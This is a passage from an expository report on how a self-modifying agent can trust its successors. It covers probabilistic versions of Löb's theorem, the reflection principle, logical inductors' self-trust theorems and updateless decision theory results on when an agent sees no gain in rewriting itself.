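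In the comments, one reader asked whether the extra error had any justification apart from blocking the proof, and another wondered whether a different proof might still succeed. An argument in Armstrong's post answers both. Suppose the system knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. It can disprove 0 = 1, so by principle 1 it can prove that "0 = 1 is false" has a probability of at least 99 per cent, and therefore that 0 = 1 has a probability of at most 1 per cent. It can then refute the claim that 0 = 1 is at least 90 per cent probable. Because a false claim implies anything, the system can prove "if 0 = 1 is at least 90 per cent probable, then 0 = 1". If a probabilistic Löb's theorem held, the system would also have to prove 0 = 1.

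So no consistent system of this kind obeys the theorem, and the extra error in principle 2 can't be zero, since the usual proof would then go through. Using probability avoids the obstacle because a probability is a single number, which can't be close to 1 for both a statement and its negation. Provability has no such limit, because a proof that 0 = 1 is false rules out a proof that it is true only if the system is consistent, and the system can't prove its own consistency.

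The counterexample is also a rather empty case of self-trust, since the system trusts itself only about something it knows it doesn't believe. Nobody should want the rule □⟨a⟩Q → Q for every Q anyway, because being 90 per cent sure of rain doesn't guarantee rain. The argument blocks a proof that self-trust is impossible, but an agent would still need a positive rule, such as calibrated trust, to rely on a successor's verdicts about open questions.

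### Why the doubts add

The third principle is ordinary probability. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of A and 90 per cent sure that A implies B. B can be false only if A is false, which has a 10 per cent chance, or if A is true and B is false anyway, which also has a 10 per cent chance. So B has at least an 80 per cent chance of being true. In general, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. This rule is usually called the union bound, as it is in Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014), which goes through the three principles in a similar way.

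A commenter on Armstrong's post thought he should multiply the probabilities instead of adding the doubts, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. Armstrong replied that the difference doesn't matter when the errors are close to zero. Each figure is correct under a different reading of the agent's confidence in the implication. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that "A implies B" is true, the most that can be guaranteed for B is 80 per cent. If instead it would be 90 per cent sure of B on learning that A is true, 81 per cent is right. Armstrong's formula uses the first reading, but his verbal explanation uses the second.

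An agent rarely stops after one inference. Suppose it starts from a premise it is certain of and draws n conclusions, each from the one before, with 1 per cent doubt about every step. The table shows how much confidence remains in the last conclusion under each reading of the 1 per cent.

| Inferences | The doubts add (1 − 0.01n) | The doubts are conditional (0.99^n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 |
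| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.134 |

For short sequences the columns hardly differ. After a hundred inferences, the guaranteed probability is zero using the sum, but still more than a third using the product. The sum's worst case can happen. Suppose we divide the possibilities into a hundred equal slices, and the first inference fails in the first slice, the second inference in the second slice, and so on. Each inference fails in only 1 per cent of the possibilities, but the last conclusion isn't true in any of them. This is like drawing every card, without replacement, from the pack of a hundred in the first section.

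### Is this the price of trusting a chain?

An agent could build up trust in a distant successor through such inferences. Agent 1 is nearly sure that agent 2 has the original goal, and nearly sure that if agent 2 has it, agent 3 will too. By the third principle, its doubt about agent 3 may be as large as the sum of these two doubts, and its doubt about agent 1,000 may be as large as the sum of 999 of them. If the 1 per cent error per step is conditional on earlier success, as in the first section, then multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the probability that the goal survives, and subtracting the summed errors from 1 gives a more cautious lower limit. Under either calculation, agent 1's trust in its successors runs out as the chain gets longer.

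Armstrong doesn't draw this conclusion. He ends by saying that his result poses no real problem for identical probabilistic systems that trust each other to within an arbitrarily small bound. A reader asked whether defining an AI that modifies itself without weakening its mathematics was still a hard problem. The reply was that this was "pretty much done", since such an agent can trust its future copies probabilistically, but that somebody would have to find a probability function that is both defined and computable. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had been more careful, writing in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which presented the logic Armstrong was analysing, that nobody had yet worked out whether or how that logic would solve the problem for a self-modifying agent.

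Neither the post nor the comments work out what a long chain of successors would cost. To do so, we have to separate the errors in self-knowledge from the doubts about the premises, though both appear as letters in the same brackets. An agent can make the errors in self-knowledge as small as it likes. If it wants to lose no more than 0.1 per cent over a thousand links, it sets each error to one in a million, and it needs no new evidence to do that. (The comments also discuss whether an endless series of errors can have a limited total effect.)

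The agent can't choose its doubts about the premises in this way. If its evidence leaves a 1 per cent chance that a rewrite has damaged its goal, a better logic won't reduce that chance. The errors that remove the Löbian obstacle do add up, but trust decays because of these doubts about the premises, which the agent would have even without the obstacle.

### Knowing your own probabilities to within any margin

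The errors in self-knowledge come from a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that an expressive language can't contain its own truth predicate, a predicate that holds for exactly the language's true sentences. The four authors showed that a language can contain something close, a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner gives to the language's own sentences.

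Write P(φ) for the probability that the reasoner actually gives to a sentence φ, and P('φ') for the term inside the language that refers to this probability. The *reflection principle* of the paper ties them together. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between 0.69 and 0.71, the agent is certain that it does. It follows, conversely, that if the agent gives any probability above zero to P('φ') lying between a and b inclusive, then P(φ) does lie in that range.

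Yudkowsky illustrates why the agent can't know its own probabilities exactly with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose the agent did know them exactly. If it gave the sentence a probability below 30 per cent, it could see that the sentence was true, so its probability would be far too low. If it gave 30 per cent or more, it could see that the sentence was false and would have to drop to zero, but at zero the sentence is true.

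The reflection principle lets the agent stay at 30 per cent because it can't know its own probability exactly. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its probability is a tiny bit under 0.3, which would make the sentence true, and a 70 per cent chance that it isn't. These beliefs are consistent with each other. The agent is still certain that its probability is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001. Some consistent assignment of this kind provably exists for the whole language at once, but the proof uses a fixed-point theorem that doesn't give a method for calculating it.

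According to *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, the authors first considered a stronger principle with "if and only if" in place of "if … then". A similar sentence, equivalent to "my probability is less than 1", makes that principle contradictory. One author commented on Yudkowsky's post that he would have preferred exact self-knowledge but could accept the limitation, since he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he writes code either.

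Armstrong's extra error arises because the reflection principle applies to conditions such as "above 90 per cent", while his box stands for "at least". An agent that gives A exactly 90 per cent can't be certain that it gives A at least 90, because it can't rule out being slightly under. It can only be certain of a slightly weaker condition, such as "above 89.999". Maurmann traces Löb's argument through the 2013 logic and finds that it breaks at this sort of conversion. The loss is tiny, but the argument works only if it ends with exactly the condition it started from.

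### Do the margins accumulate over nested levels?

Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 0.92. By the reflection principle, it is certain that its probability for φ is above 0.9. That certainty is a probability of 1, which is above 0.999, so the agent is also certain that it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that its probability for φ is above 0.9. We can repeat this for any number of levels. Each level adds a bound just below 1, but the bound of 0.9 on φ stays the same, so repeating the reflection principle doesn't weaken the original claim.

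Nothing is lost on the way back either. Suppose the agent is certain of the claim "I am more than 99.9 per cent sure that my probability for φ is above 0.9". By the converse principle, it gives at least 99.9 per cent to "my probability for φ is above 0.9". That figure is above zero, so by the same principle its probability for φ is at least 0.9. The 99.9 per cent is not a discount that applies at every level, because if the agent gives any positive probability to a claim of this kind about its own probabilities, the claim is true, except possibly at the end point.

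Armstrong's second principle can also be used less efficiently, so that the errors accumulate in the original probability. Suppose the system starts from "A is at least 90 per cent probable" and concludes that it is nearly sure that A is at least 89.99 per cent probable. It then applies the principle again inside that conclusion, to the 89.99 per cent, and gets 89.98. After a thousand levels, an error of 0.01 percentage points per level lowers the bound from 90 per cent to 80. An error of 0.0001 points per level would lower it only to 89.9.

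The difference is like that between two carpenters who each cut a thousand boards. One measures every board against the first, so each is accurate to within the width of a pencil line. The other measures each board against the previous one, so her last board may be off by a thousand pencil lines. The agent in the 2013 logic is like the first carpenter, and it can also make the pencil line as thin as it likes.

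A real agent can't do the second of these things. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that no computable function can give every theorem of ordinary arithmetic a probability above one half and every sentence that arithmetic refutes a probability below one half. The function P in the paper does this, so no program can calculate P. Another commenter suggested thinking of P as the limit of an endless sequence of improving approximations, with the agent's knowledge of itself off by an infinitely small amount. Any finite number of infinitely small errors still adds up to an infinitely small error. But a working agent has to stop at one of the approximations, and its margin is then an ordinary positive number.

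If that margin is 0.001, an agent that starts out 90 per cent sure of a statement and measures each level against the previous one can guarantee only 80 per cent after 100 levels and nothing after 900. This decline is linear and reaches zero, whereas the geometric decay in the first section only approaches it. The actual errors may partly cancel, in which case the final probability is much better than the guarantee.

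Such an agent could get more precision by using more computation. Suppose it estimates its own probabilities by running a slightly random judgement many times and counting the results. With N runs, the usual 95 per cent margin is at most about 1/√N, so a margin of 0.001 takes a million runs. To keep the total margin to 0.01 over a thousand levels, the agent needs a margin of 0.00001 at each level, which takes ten billion runs per level. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic matter far less. A standard 64-bit number has a rounding error of around one part in 10^16, so even a billion roundings add up to at most about one part in ten million.

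Even a wider margin may not let the agent accept the reflection principle as a general statement. The agent knows the principle only case by case, being certain of the right answer for each particular sentence and pair of bounds. The general statement that the principle holds for all sentences is true, but according to a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the agent gives it probability zero. A later post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, extends the negative result. An agent that satisfies the 2013 principle can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, but it can't give any positive probability to the combined claim that they are coherent and satisfy a general version of the principle. A commenter there thought Christiano had a proof that the agent still can't accept the general statement with a fixed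 margin, if the margin is small enough. But nobody in the discussion had written the proof down, and according to another comment, it might rule out only a slightly stronger statement.

### Why knowing yourself is not trusting a successor

Self-knowledge is nearly enough for an agent to trust an exact copy of itself. If the agent knows to within a tiny error that it gives φ 90 per cent, it knows that its copy does too, and so the two agree. But most of the problem concerns successors that aren't identical. The much more capable successors that concern Fallenstein and Soares in *Vingean Reflection* will have learned things and finished calculations that their predecessor hasn't, so their probabilities will differ. The 2013 principle relates P(φ) to P('φ') and doesn't cover a second agent with its own probability function.

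Philosophers who study rational belief also distinguish the two matters. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, call an agent introspective if it is certain what its own probabilities are. Their Reflection principle, which differs from the one in the 2013 paper, requires an agent's probabilities to match its estimates of its future probabilities. A person can be introspective and sensibly reject Reflection. Someone about to drink a bottle of wine may know exactly how confident she is now that she can drive home safely. She expects to be more confident at midnight, but she shouldn't adopt that confidence in advance.

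Trusting even a copy is a problem, because the copy will go on to consider sentences that its predecessor hasn't thought about. To trust it on those sentences, the agent would want the general statement, which it can't believe. ZFC's trust in itself, described in the first section, has the same limit.

Trust between successors can also fail when no doubt has accumulated. The procrastination paradox from the first section is an example, and *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* refers to a proof that Christiano's logic falls into it. If every agent is certain that a later one will do the task, the per-step error is zero and the chain's calculated survival probability is 1, yet no agent ever does the task.

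The 30 per cent sentence shows that the logic falls far short of calibrated trust, even in the agent's own beliefs. The sentence claims that the agent's probability for it is below 0.3, and the agent gives it 30 per cent. Suppose the agent now learns that its probability is not below 0.3. Calibrated trust would have it keep a probability of 0.3 or a little more, but it has just learned that the sentence is false, so its probability must drop to zero. The sharp boundary at 0.3 causes this problem. The work on logical inductors that began in 2016 replaces it with a gradual boundary, and also covers an agent's trust in what it will believe much later.

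## Logical inductors: trusting a distant later self directly

In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also guessed at a rule for what a probabilistic agent should believe about its successor. Write P1 for agent 1's probabilities and P2 for those of its successor, agent 2. Their formula, numbered 7.22, applies to a statement φ and a number p:

P1(φ is true and P2(φ) = p) = p × P1(P2(φ) = p)

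Suppose agent 1 thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that agent 2 will give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8. By the rule, agent 1 must think there is a 40 per cent chance both that agent 2 will say 0.8 and that it will rain. Agent 1's probability of rain, given that agent 2 says 0.8, is then 40/50, or 0.8. The rule is therefore another form of the calibrated trust described in the first section.

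### Exact trust passes along a chain

Agent 1 can extend this trust to agent 3 in full under two assumptions. First, agent 1 applies the rule to every statement, including statements about what agent 3 will believe, so that it defers to agent 2's whole set of probabilities. Second, agent 1 is certain that agent 2 applies the rule to agent 3, whatever probabilities agent 2 turns out to have.

If we add up the rule over all the probabilities agent 2 might give a statement, the left sides sum to agent 1's own probability for the statement, and the right sides sum to the probability agent 1 expects agent 2 to give on average. So the two are equal. For example, if agent 1 thinks agent 2 is equally likely to give rain a probability of 0.8 or 0.3, agent 1's own probability of rain must be 0.55.

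Let B be the statement "agent 3 gives φ probability p", and C the statement "agent 3 gives φ probability p, and φ is true".

1. Agent 2 applies the rule to agent 3, so agent 1 is certain that P2(C) = p × P2(B).
2. The value that agent 1 expects for P2(C) is therefore p times the value it expects for P2(B).
3. By the fact about averages, these expected values are P1(C) and P1(B).
4. So P1(C) = p × P1(B), which is the rule between agent 1 and agent 3.

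Agent 1 can repeat the argument to reach agent 4 or agent 1,000, as long as it is certain that every agent along the way applies the rule to the next one. No factor below 1 appears at any step.

Some ordinary chains meet these conditions, such as a firm's successive actuaries, if they all start from the same initial probabilities, update them correctly on evidence, know their own estimates, and inherit every record their predecessors kept. Each actuary knows everything the earlier ones knew and perhaps more, so the founder should adopt the thousandth actuary's estimate of a risk as readily as the second's.

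The certainty in the second assumption matters, though. If the founder is only 99 per cent sure that each actuary will train the next one properly, the chance that everybody so far has been properly trained is a survival probability, and it decays geometrically. Calibrated trust removes the decay from the successors' ordinary mistakes about the world, but not the decay from doubt about whether they still reason correctly.

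### When every link is slightly off

Real agents would follow the rule only approximately. We say an agent trusts its successor *to within δ* if, for every quantity between 0 and 1, the value the agent expects differs by at most δ from the value it expects its successor to expect. A statement counts as a quantity equal to 1 if true and 0 if false.

Suppose every agent trusts the next to within δ, and agent 1 is certain of this. Three gaps then separate agent 1's estimate of a quantity from the estimate it expects agent 3 to make:

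- agent 1's estimate may differ by δ from the one it expects agent 2 to make;
- agent 2's estimate may differ by δ from the one that agent 2 expects agent 3 to make;
- agent 1 and agent 2 may differ by δ in what they expect agent 3's estimate to be, since that estimate is itself a quantity between 0 and 1.

The total gap is at most 3δ for two links. Each further link adds at most 2δ, so n links give at most (2n − 1)δ. With δ at 0.001, the gap could be 0.019 after 10 links and 0.199 after 100. After 500 links it could be 0.999, which leaves almost no guarantee.

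This guarantee stops being useful sooner than the product from the first section, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times is still 0.61. But the sum assumes that all the errors go in the same direction, for example because each successor is a little more optimistic than its predecessor would be with the same information. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they would mostly cancel, and the total after 500 links would typically be a few hundredths. Agent 1 can also correct for a bias it knows about. If each successor adds a tenth of a percentage point, agent 1 can subtract ten points from what the hundredth one reports.

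A more serious problem is that a small average error can hide a large error about a rare verdict. Suppose agent 1 thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a distant successor will announce that disaster is 95 per cent likely. A margin of 0.001 is as large as the chance of that announcement, so agent 1 could stay within the margin and still plan to ignore the warning completely.

### Why the exact rule cannot cover every statement

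The forum post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* proposed the same rule for an agent's beliefs about its own later beliefs. Its example is an agent that could save energy by replacing its reasoning engine with a generator of pseudo-random answers, so it needs some reason to think that its own reasoning is worth the energy. The post tentatively argues that Löb's theorem rules out the exact rule, and raises the possibility that a version allowing an error of 0.01 might be consistent.

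We can answer the question with a variant of the 30 per cent sentence from the previous section. Let L be "agent 2 will give this statement a probability below 0.5", and suppose that agent 2 reports its probabilities to a fixed number of decimal places. If agent 2 reports 0.5 or more, L is false. The left side of the rule is then zero, so agent 1 must give that report zero probability. If agent 2 reports some p below 0.5, L is true. The left side is then the probability of that report, and the right side is p times the same probability, so it must again be zero. Agent 1 therefore gives every possible report zero probability, although agent 2 has to make one of them.

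Allowing an error of 0.01 doesn't help. For reports of 0.5 or more, the left side is still zero, but the looser rule requires it to be at least 0.49 times the chance of such a report. For lower reports, the left side equals the full chance of such a report, but the looser rule requires it to be less than 0.51 times that chance.

The trouble arises when agent 1 conditions on an exact report. If it learns only that the report is very close to 0.5, it can't tell which side of 0.5 the report is on, so a probability of about 0.5 for L is sensible.

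### A market in mathematical statements

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues found a way to have this kind of blurred trust without contradiction. Their work concerns uncertainty about facts that are already settled but hard to work out. Yuan's introductory post, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each possible digit a chance of about one in ten, although nothing about the digit is random. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this doubt because it treats reasoners as logically omniscient.

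Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. P_n(φ), the reasoner's probability for φ on day n, is that day's price for a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. As the days pass, a slow theorem-prover publishes more and more proved statements. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares in response to each day's prices. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

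The paper constructs a logical inductor by combining all the efficient traders into a single large trader, giving each a smaller weight the later it comes in a list. Every day the algorithm looks for prices that let the combined trader gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. These limits add up to less than a dollar, however long the market runs. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must change gradually as the price changes. A comment on Yuan's post, which calls the traders bookies, gives the example of a bookie that would like to offer the reasoner a bet in favour of a statement if its probability is above 60 per cent, and a bet against it otherwise. The bookie has to switch gradually between the two offers over a small interval around 60 per cent, and somewhere in that interval it offers no bet.

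Prices that no efficient trader can exploit must reflect any pattern that an efficient program could find. If shares that pay $1 when a particular distant digit of π is a 7 kept selling for 20 cents, a trader could sell one for every such digit and keep making money. So the price settles at about 10 cents, as long as there is no quick way to predict the digits.

The inductor also avoids the loss of logical strength that limited the proof-based chains. An inductor whose theorem-prover uses only ordinary arithmetic comes to expect that no proof in arithmetic up to a given length ends in a contradiction, even when that length grows faster than any formula we would normally write down. It learns the same about ZFC, a much stronger system, assuming that ZFC is consistent. An agent with such beliefs has no reason to insist that its successor reason in a weaker system. However, its probability for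 the general statement that arithmetic is consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1.

### Trusting a much later self in one step

An inductor can also have opinions about its own future prices. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be a list of statements that an efficient program can write out, one for each day. Let f(n) be some day later than n, and let E_n stand for the average value that the inductor expects on day n. One of the theorems in *Logical Induction* is

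P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n))

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The inductor's probability today matches the probability that it expects to have on day f(n). A more general theorem replaces the statements with quantities between 0 and 1, as in the definition of trust to within δ.

Roughly, this holds because a trader could profit if it didn't. Suppose φ_n sells for 40 cents today, and a second share, which will pay whatever φ_n costs on day f(n), sells for 60. A trader buys the first and sells the second. On day f(n) the trader sells φ_n at that day's price, uses the money to settle the second share, and keeps 20 cents whatever the price is. If gaps of this size kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor they have to die out.

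The trader needs to know when day f(n) has arrived, so a program must be able to compute f(n) in a time no greater than some fixed power of f(n). This rules out some short delays, such as one that is either one or two days depending on the outcome of an enormous calculation. But for any computable delay, some permitted delay is at least as long. For example, if f(n) = 2^n, the inductor on day 100 forecasts its beliefs on day 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 days later.

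The inductor's trust in its later self therefore doesn't depend on trusting each day in between. If it did, about 10^30 tiny errors would add up, and their total might not be small even if the errors shrank to zero. Errors of 1/n, for example, shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit. The theorem for f(n) = 2^n involves only one error, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

This result is about averages, and trust also has to cover what the inductor would believe on learning a particular future verdict. The self-trust theorem does this:

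E_n(1(φ_n) × S) ≳ p × E_n(S)

Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. S depends on the price of φ_n on day f(n). It is 0 if that price is p or less, and rises linearly to 1 at a price slightly above p. The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least the right side minus an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. If we ignore the gradual edge of S, the left side is the probability that φ_n is true and the later self gives it a probability above p. The right side is p times the probability that the later self gives it a probability above p. So this is Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's formula with "more than p" in place of "exactly p" and "at least" in place of "equals".

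Even if the inductor now doubts φ, its probability for φ, conditional on its later being more than 95 per cent sure, is at least 95 per cent. Another theorem in the paper allows other gradual weights in place of the switch and gives an approximate equality. For example, with a weight that picks out later prices between 0.69 and 0.71, the inductor's probability today, given such a later price, is also between 0.69 and 0.71 in the long run.

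The gradual edge deals with the paradoxical statement L, which here becomes "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Given that the later price is 0.5 or more, the inductor assigns L a probability close to zero, because L is then false. Given only that the later price is very close to 0.5, it assigns L a probability of about 0.5. So the inductor trusts its later self in general, but can still predict that its later self will get some statements about itself wrong.

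I think the most important point for the compounding argument is that nobody built this trust in. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have. The researchers designed the inductor to meet only two of them: a program can compute its probabilities, and no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten properties, including self-trust, follow.

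The later self only partly deserves this trust. If the inductor gives infinitely many statements on a list a probability of about 80 per cent, and the proportion of them that are true settles down, it settles at 80 per cent. But the proportion might never settle. *Logical Induction* describes a list of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own far-off digit of π, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A sensible reasoner that can't work out the digits gives each statement a probability of 50 per cent, but may then find that a billion in a row are true.

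The guarantee is stronger when answers arrive quickly. If an efficient program can find out how earlier predictions turned out before the inductor has to make the next one, any bias that such a program could detect shrinks toward zero. Questions about distant successors are unlikely to be answered that quickly, because nobody learns what the thousandth successor does until it acts.

### A weaker principle that also survives a chain

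Philosophers have found a problem with exact deference that doesn't involve paradoxical sentences. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, considers the rule that you should believe a claim to degree t if you learn that better-informed evidence supports it to that degree. Dorst uses a 1997 theorem of Dov Samet to argue that, under this rule, nobody can rationally be unsure of what their own evidence supports.

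In Dorst's example, three engineers with the same evidence disagree about whether a plane is safe. One puts the probability at 0.5, another at 0.9, and the third, Mil, at 0.7. Mil isn't sure which of them has judged the evidence correctly. She was inclined to think the plane's controls don't handle smoothly, but raised her estimate out of respect for the most optimistic engineer. If she now learns that 0.7 was the right response to the evidence, she learns that the optimist was wrong, and should lower her estimate to 0.6. A successor could be in Mil's position. If it doesn't know its own probabilities exactly, then telling agent 1 what they are gives agent 1 information that the successor doesn't have.

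Dorst proposes a weaker principle called *Trust*: if better-informed evidence makes a claim at least t likely, then the claim is at least t likely, and this still holds when we add any further piece of information to both sides. Like the self-trust theorem, it uses a threshold. Mil can follow *Trust* and still be unsure of herself.

Dorst argues that you Trust a body of evidence exactly when, for any choice, you expect to choose at least as well by relying on it as by relying on what you know now. If that is right, Trust passes along a chain too. Suppose agent 1 trusts agent 2, and is certain that agent 2 trusts agent 3. For any choice, agent 1 can offer agent 2 a different one, between a particular option and whatever agent 3 would recommend. Agent 2 will be content to follow agent 3. Since agent 1 expects to do at least as well by relying on agent 2 as by picking that option, it must also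 expect agent 3's recommendation to be at least as good as the option. This holds for every option, so agent 1 trusts agent 3 as well, with no loss.

Like the derivation for the exact rule, this requires agent 1 to be certain that agent 2 trusts agent 3. The weaker principle allows for agents that are unsure of their own probabilities, but each agent still needs to know how the next one treats its own successor.

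### How far the theorems reach

The theorems about logical inductors hold in the limit as the number of days goes to infinity, so they imply nothing about any particular day. You could replace the first billion days of prices with arbitrary numbers and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a limited amount in a limited time. If a chain has only a thousand links, all of them might fall in the period when the theorems don't justify the inductor's trust in its later self.

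A faster algorithm might shorten that period, but no program can compute in general when it ends. Suppose a program could name, for each provable statement and each level short of certainty, such as 99 per cent, a day after which the statement's price always stays above that level. We could then decide whether any given statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price below some level after the day the program named for that level. One of the searches has to succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below 100 per cent. But logicians have proved that no program can decide provability in a system strong enough to describe computations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

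A second limit matters more for self-modification. Day f(n) is a later stage of the same program, with the same rule for setting prices. The profit argument depends on this, because the trader buys and later sells in the same market. If the agent replaced its price-setting rule, the trader would have nowhere to sell, and nothing would force today's prices to match the ones the agent expects from the new design.

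Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, pointed out in the comments on Yuan's post that if some efficient procedure makes accurate guesses about mathematics, a trader can use it to bet, and the inductor has to become at least as accurate. In the long run, an inductor therefore has little to gain from a redesign, since it already does as well as any efficient predictor it could become. But an agent that has to act this year would redesign itself to become faster, and a long-run guarantee doesn't help it. It would have to judge the new design by its record so far, or by an argument about how the design works, and either could leave some doubt at each step.

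The last limit is that the theorems are only about beliefs. An inductor has no goals, takes no actions, and doesn't even choose which questions to think about, so it can't prevent its later self from existing. If the agent offered $10 to kill itself were a logical inductor, it could expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. To turn down the money, it would also have to expect its later self to use those beliefs to do something worth more than $10.

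## Expected-utility agents that see no gain in modifying themselves

An agent that maximises expected utility can make that comparison. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its *utility*, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sets out conditions under which such an agent would leave its later self alone. The paper splits an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if, given a particular set of possible modifications to the other, it would not prefer to make any of them. A design *tiles* if its earlier moments trust its later ones.

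An agent trusts its later self, in this sense, if it expects no gain from modifying itself. It can expect that later self to fail four times in ten and still trust it if every available modification would make things worse. The later self's mistakes count against trust only if a modification would prevent them.

### Deciding as if in advance

Their agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under UDT, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to doing before it knew which situation it would face. It therefore compares actions using its original probabilities, called its *prior*, without updating them on what it has observed.

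Suppose Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average, and one that would refuse can expect nothing. But once an ordinary agent sees heads, paying is a pure loss, so it refuses. If it thinks about this before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays, so its design doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays on heads, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

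Dai proposed two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole *policy* at once, meaning a list of responses, one for each observation the agent might make. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time and has to guess at the others, which can go wrong. Suppose an experimenter asks a UDT 1.0 agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory, and asks again, telling it that this is the second press. The agent knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, red looks better for this press too. It can reason the same way each time and end up with $5 instead of $10.

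### From whole policies to single responses

No theorem of this kind can hold if the world rewards or punishes self-modification itself. Demski and colleagues call a decision problem fair if success depends on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. For example, a fair problem can punish agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. In their model, every self-modifying act also has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. A robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to.

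Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1 and assumes only *policy fairness*, which means that a policy's value depends solely on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. The robot, for example, can pretend to solder and later choose to do what the new wiring would have forced it to do. Both policies have the same value, so the self-modifying one is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one calculation. The agent at one moment never has to trust itself at another moment without being able to predict its choices, as the Vingean principle requires.

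The second theorem is about UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called *policy coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good to the agent as the response it actually makes. This excludes traps like the red button. The robot can't strictly prefer to solder, because the policy of pretending is equally good overall, so pretending must look at least as good to it as soldering. The proof is sound, but Demski and colleagues call its premise "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts itself only because we assumed that it believes its decisions are good.

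For the third theorem, they replace these two assumptions with five narrower ones:

- *Limited self-modification*: a self-modifying act changes exactly one other response, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: a self-modifying act is worth as much as its harmless double together with the changed response happening anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: "argmax" is the mathematical name for the option with the highest value. Take the best pair of responses, one now and one later. The agent may not know which later response this pair contains, but it expects at least as much from "whatever later response the best pair contains" as from the best pair it could spell out.
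- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, although it need not know what the rule will recommend.

Suppose the robot could solder its circuits today so that it closes a valve when an alarm sounds tomorrow. The proof compares this with the alternatives in six steps:

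1. By fine-grained fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder today and closing the valve tomorrow.
2. This is worth no more than the best ordinary act today and closing the valve tomorrow.
3. This is worth no more than the best ordinary act today and the best response tomorrow.
4. By faith in joint argmax, this is worth no more than the best ordinary act today and "whatever response the best pair contains" tomorrow.
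5. By action coordination, that response is the one the UDT 1.0 rule will pick.
6. By knowledge of decision procedure, the robot already expects the rule to pick tomorrow's response, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary act today.

So soldering is worth no more than the best ordinary act. The robot reaches this conclusion without predicting what it will do when the alarm sounds, something the first theorem lacked. Demski and colleagues add that faith in joint argmax comes close to breaking the Vingean principle, since it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs would give an agent some reason for such faith, but only in the long run, and faith in joint argmax allows no error.

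An earlier variant in an appendix makes the stricter coordination assumption that learning one response never changes which other response is best. That assumption fails for someone choosing both between a hike and a dance and between boots and dancing shoes. The third theorem covers her choice, provided that she expects to hike and that the best combination includes boots.

### What follows for a long chain

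The theorem covers only limited self-modification, which excludes successors that build further successors, and so most of this report's subject. The robot may solder itself so that it closes a valve tomorrow, but not so that it solders itself again tomorrow. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent wanting to start a chain of successors.

The theorem does provide a kind of permanence. It applies to every observation, so the agent has no reason to change any single response on the first day or the millionth. If the assumptions hold exactly, no loss builds up in between. A UDT agent also uses the same prior and utilities at every moment, so the agent at the first moment can directly judge the agent at the millionth.

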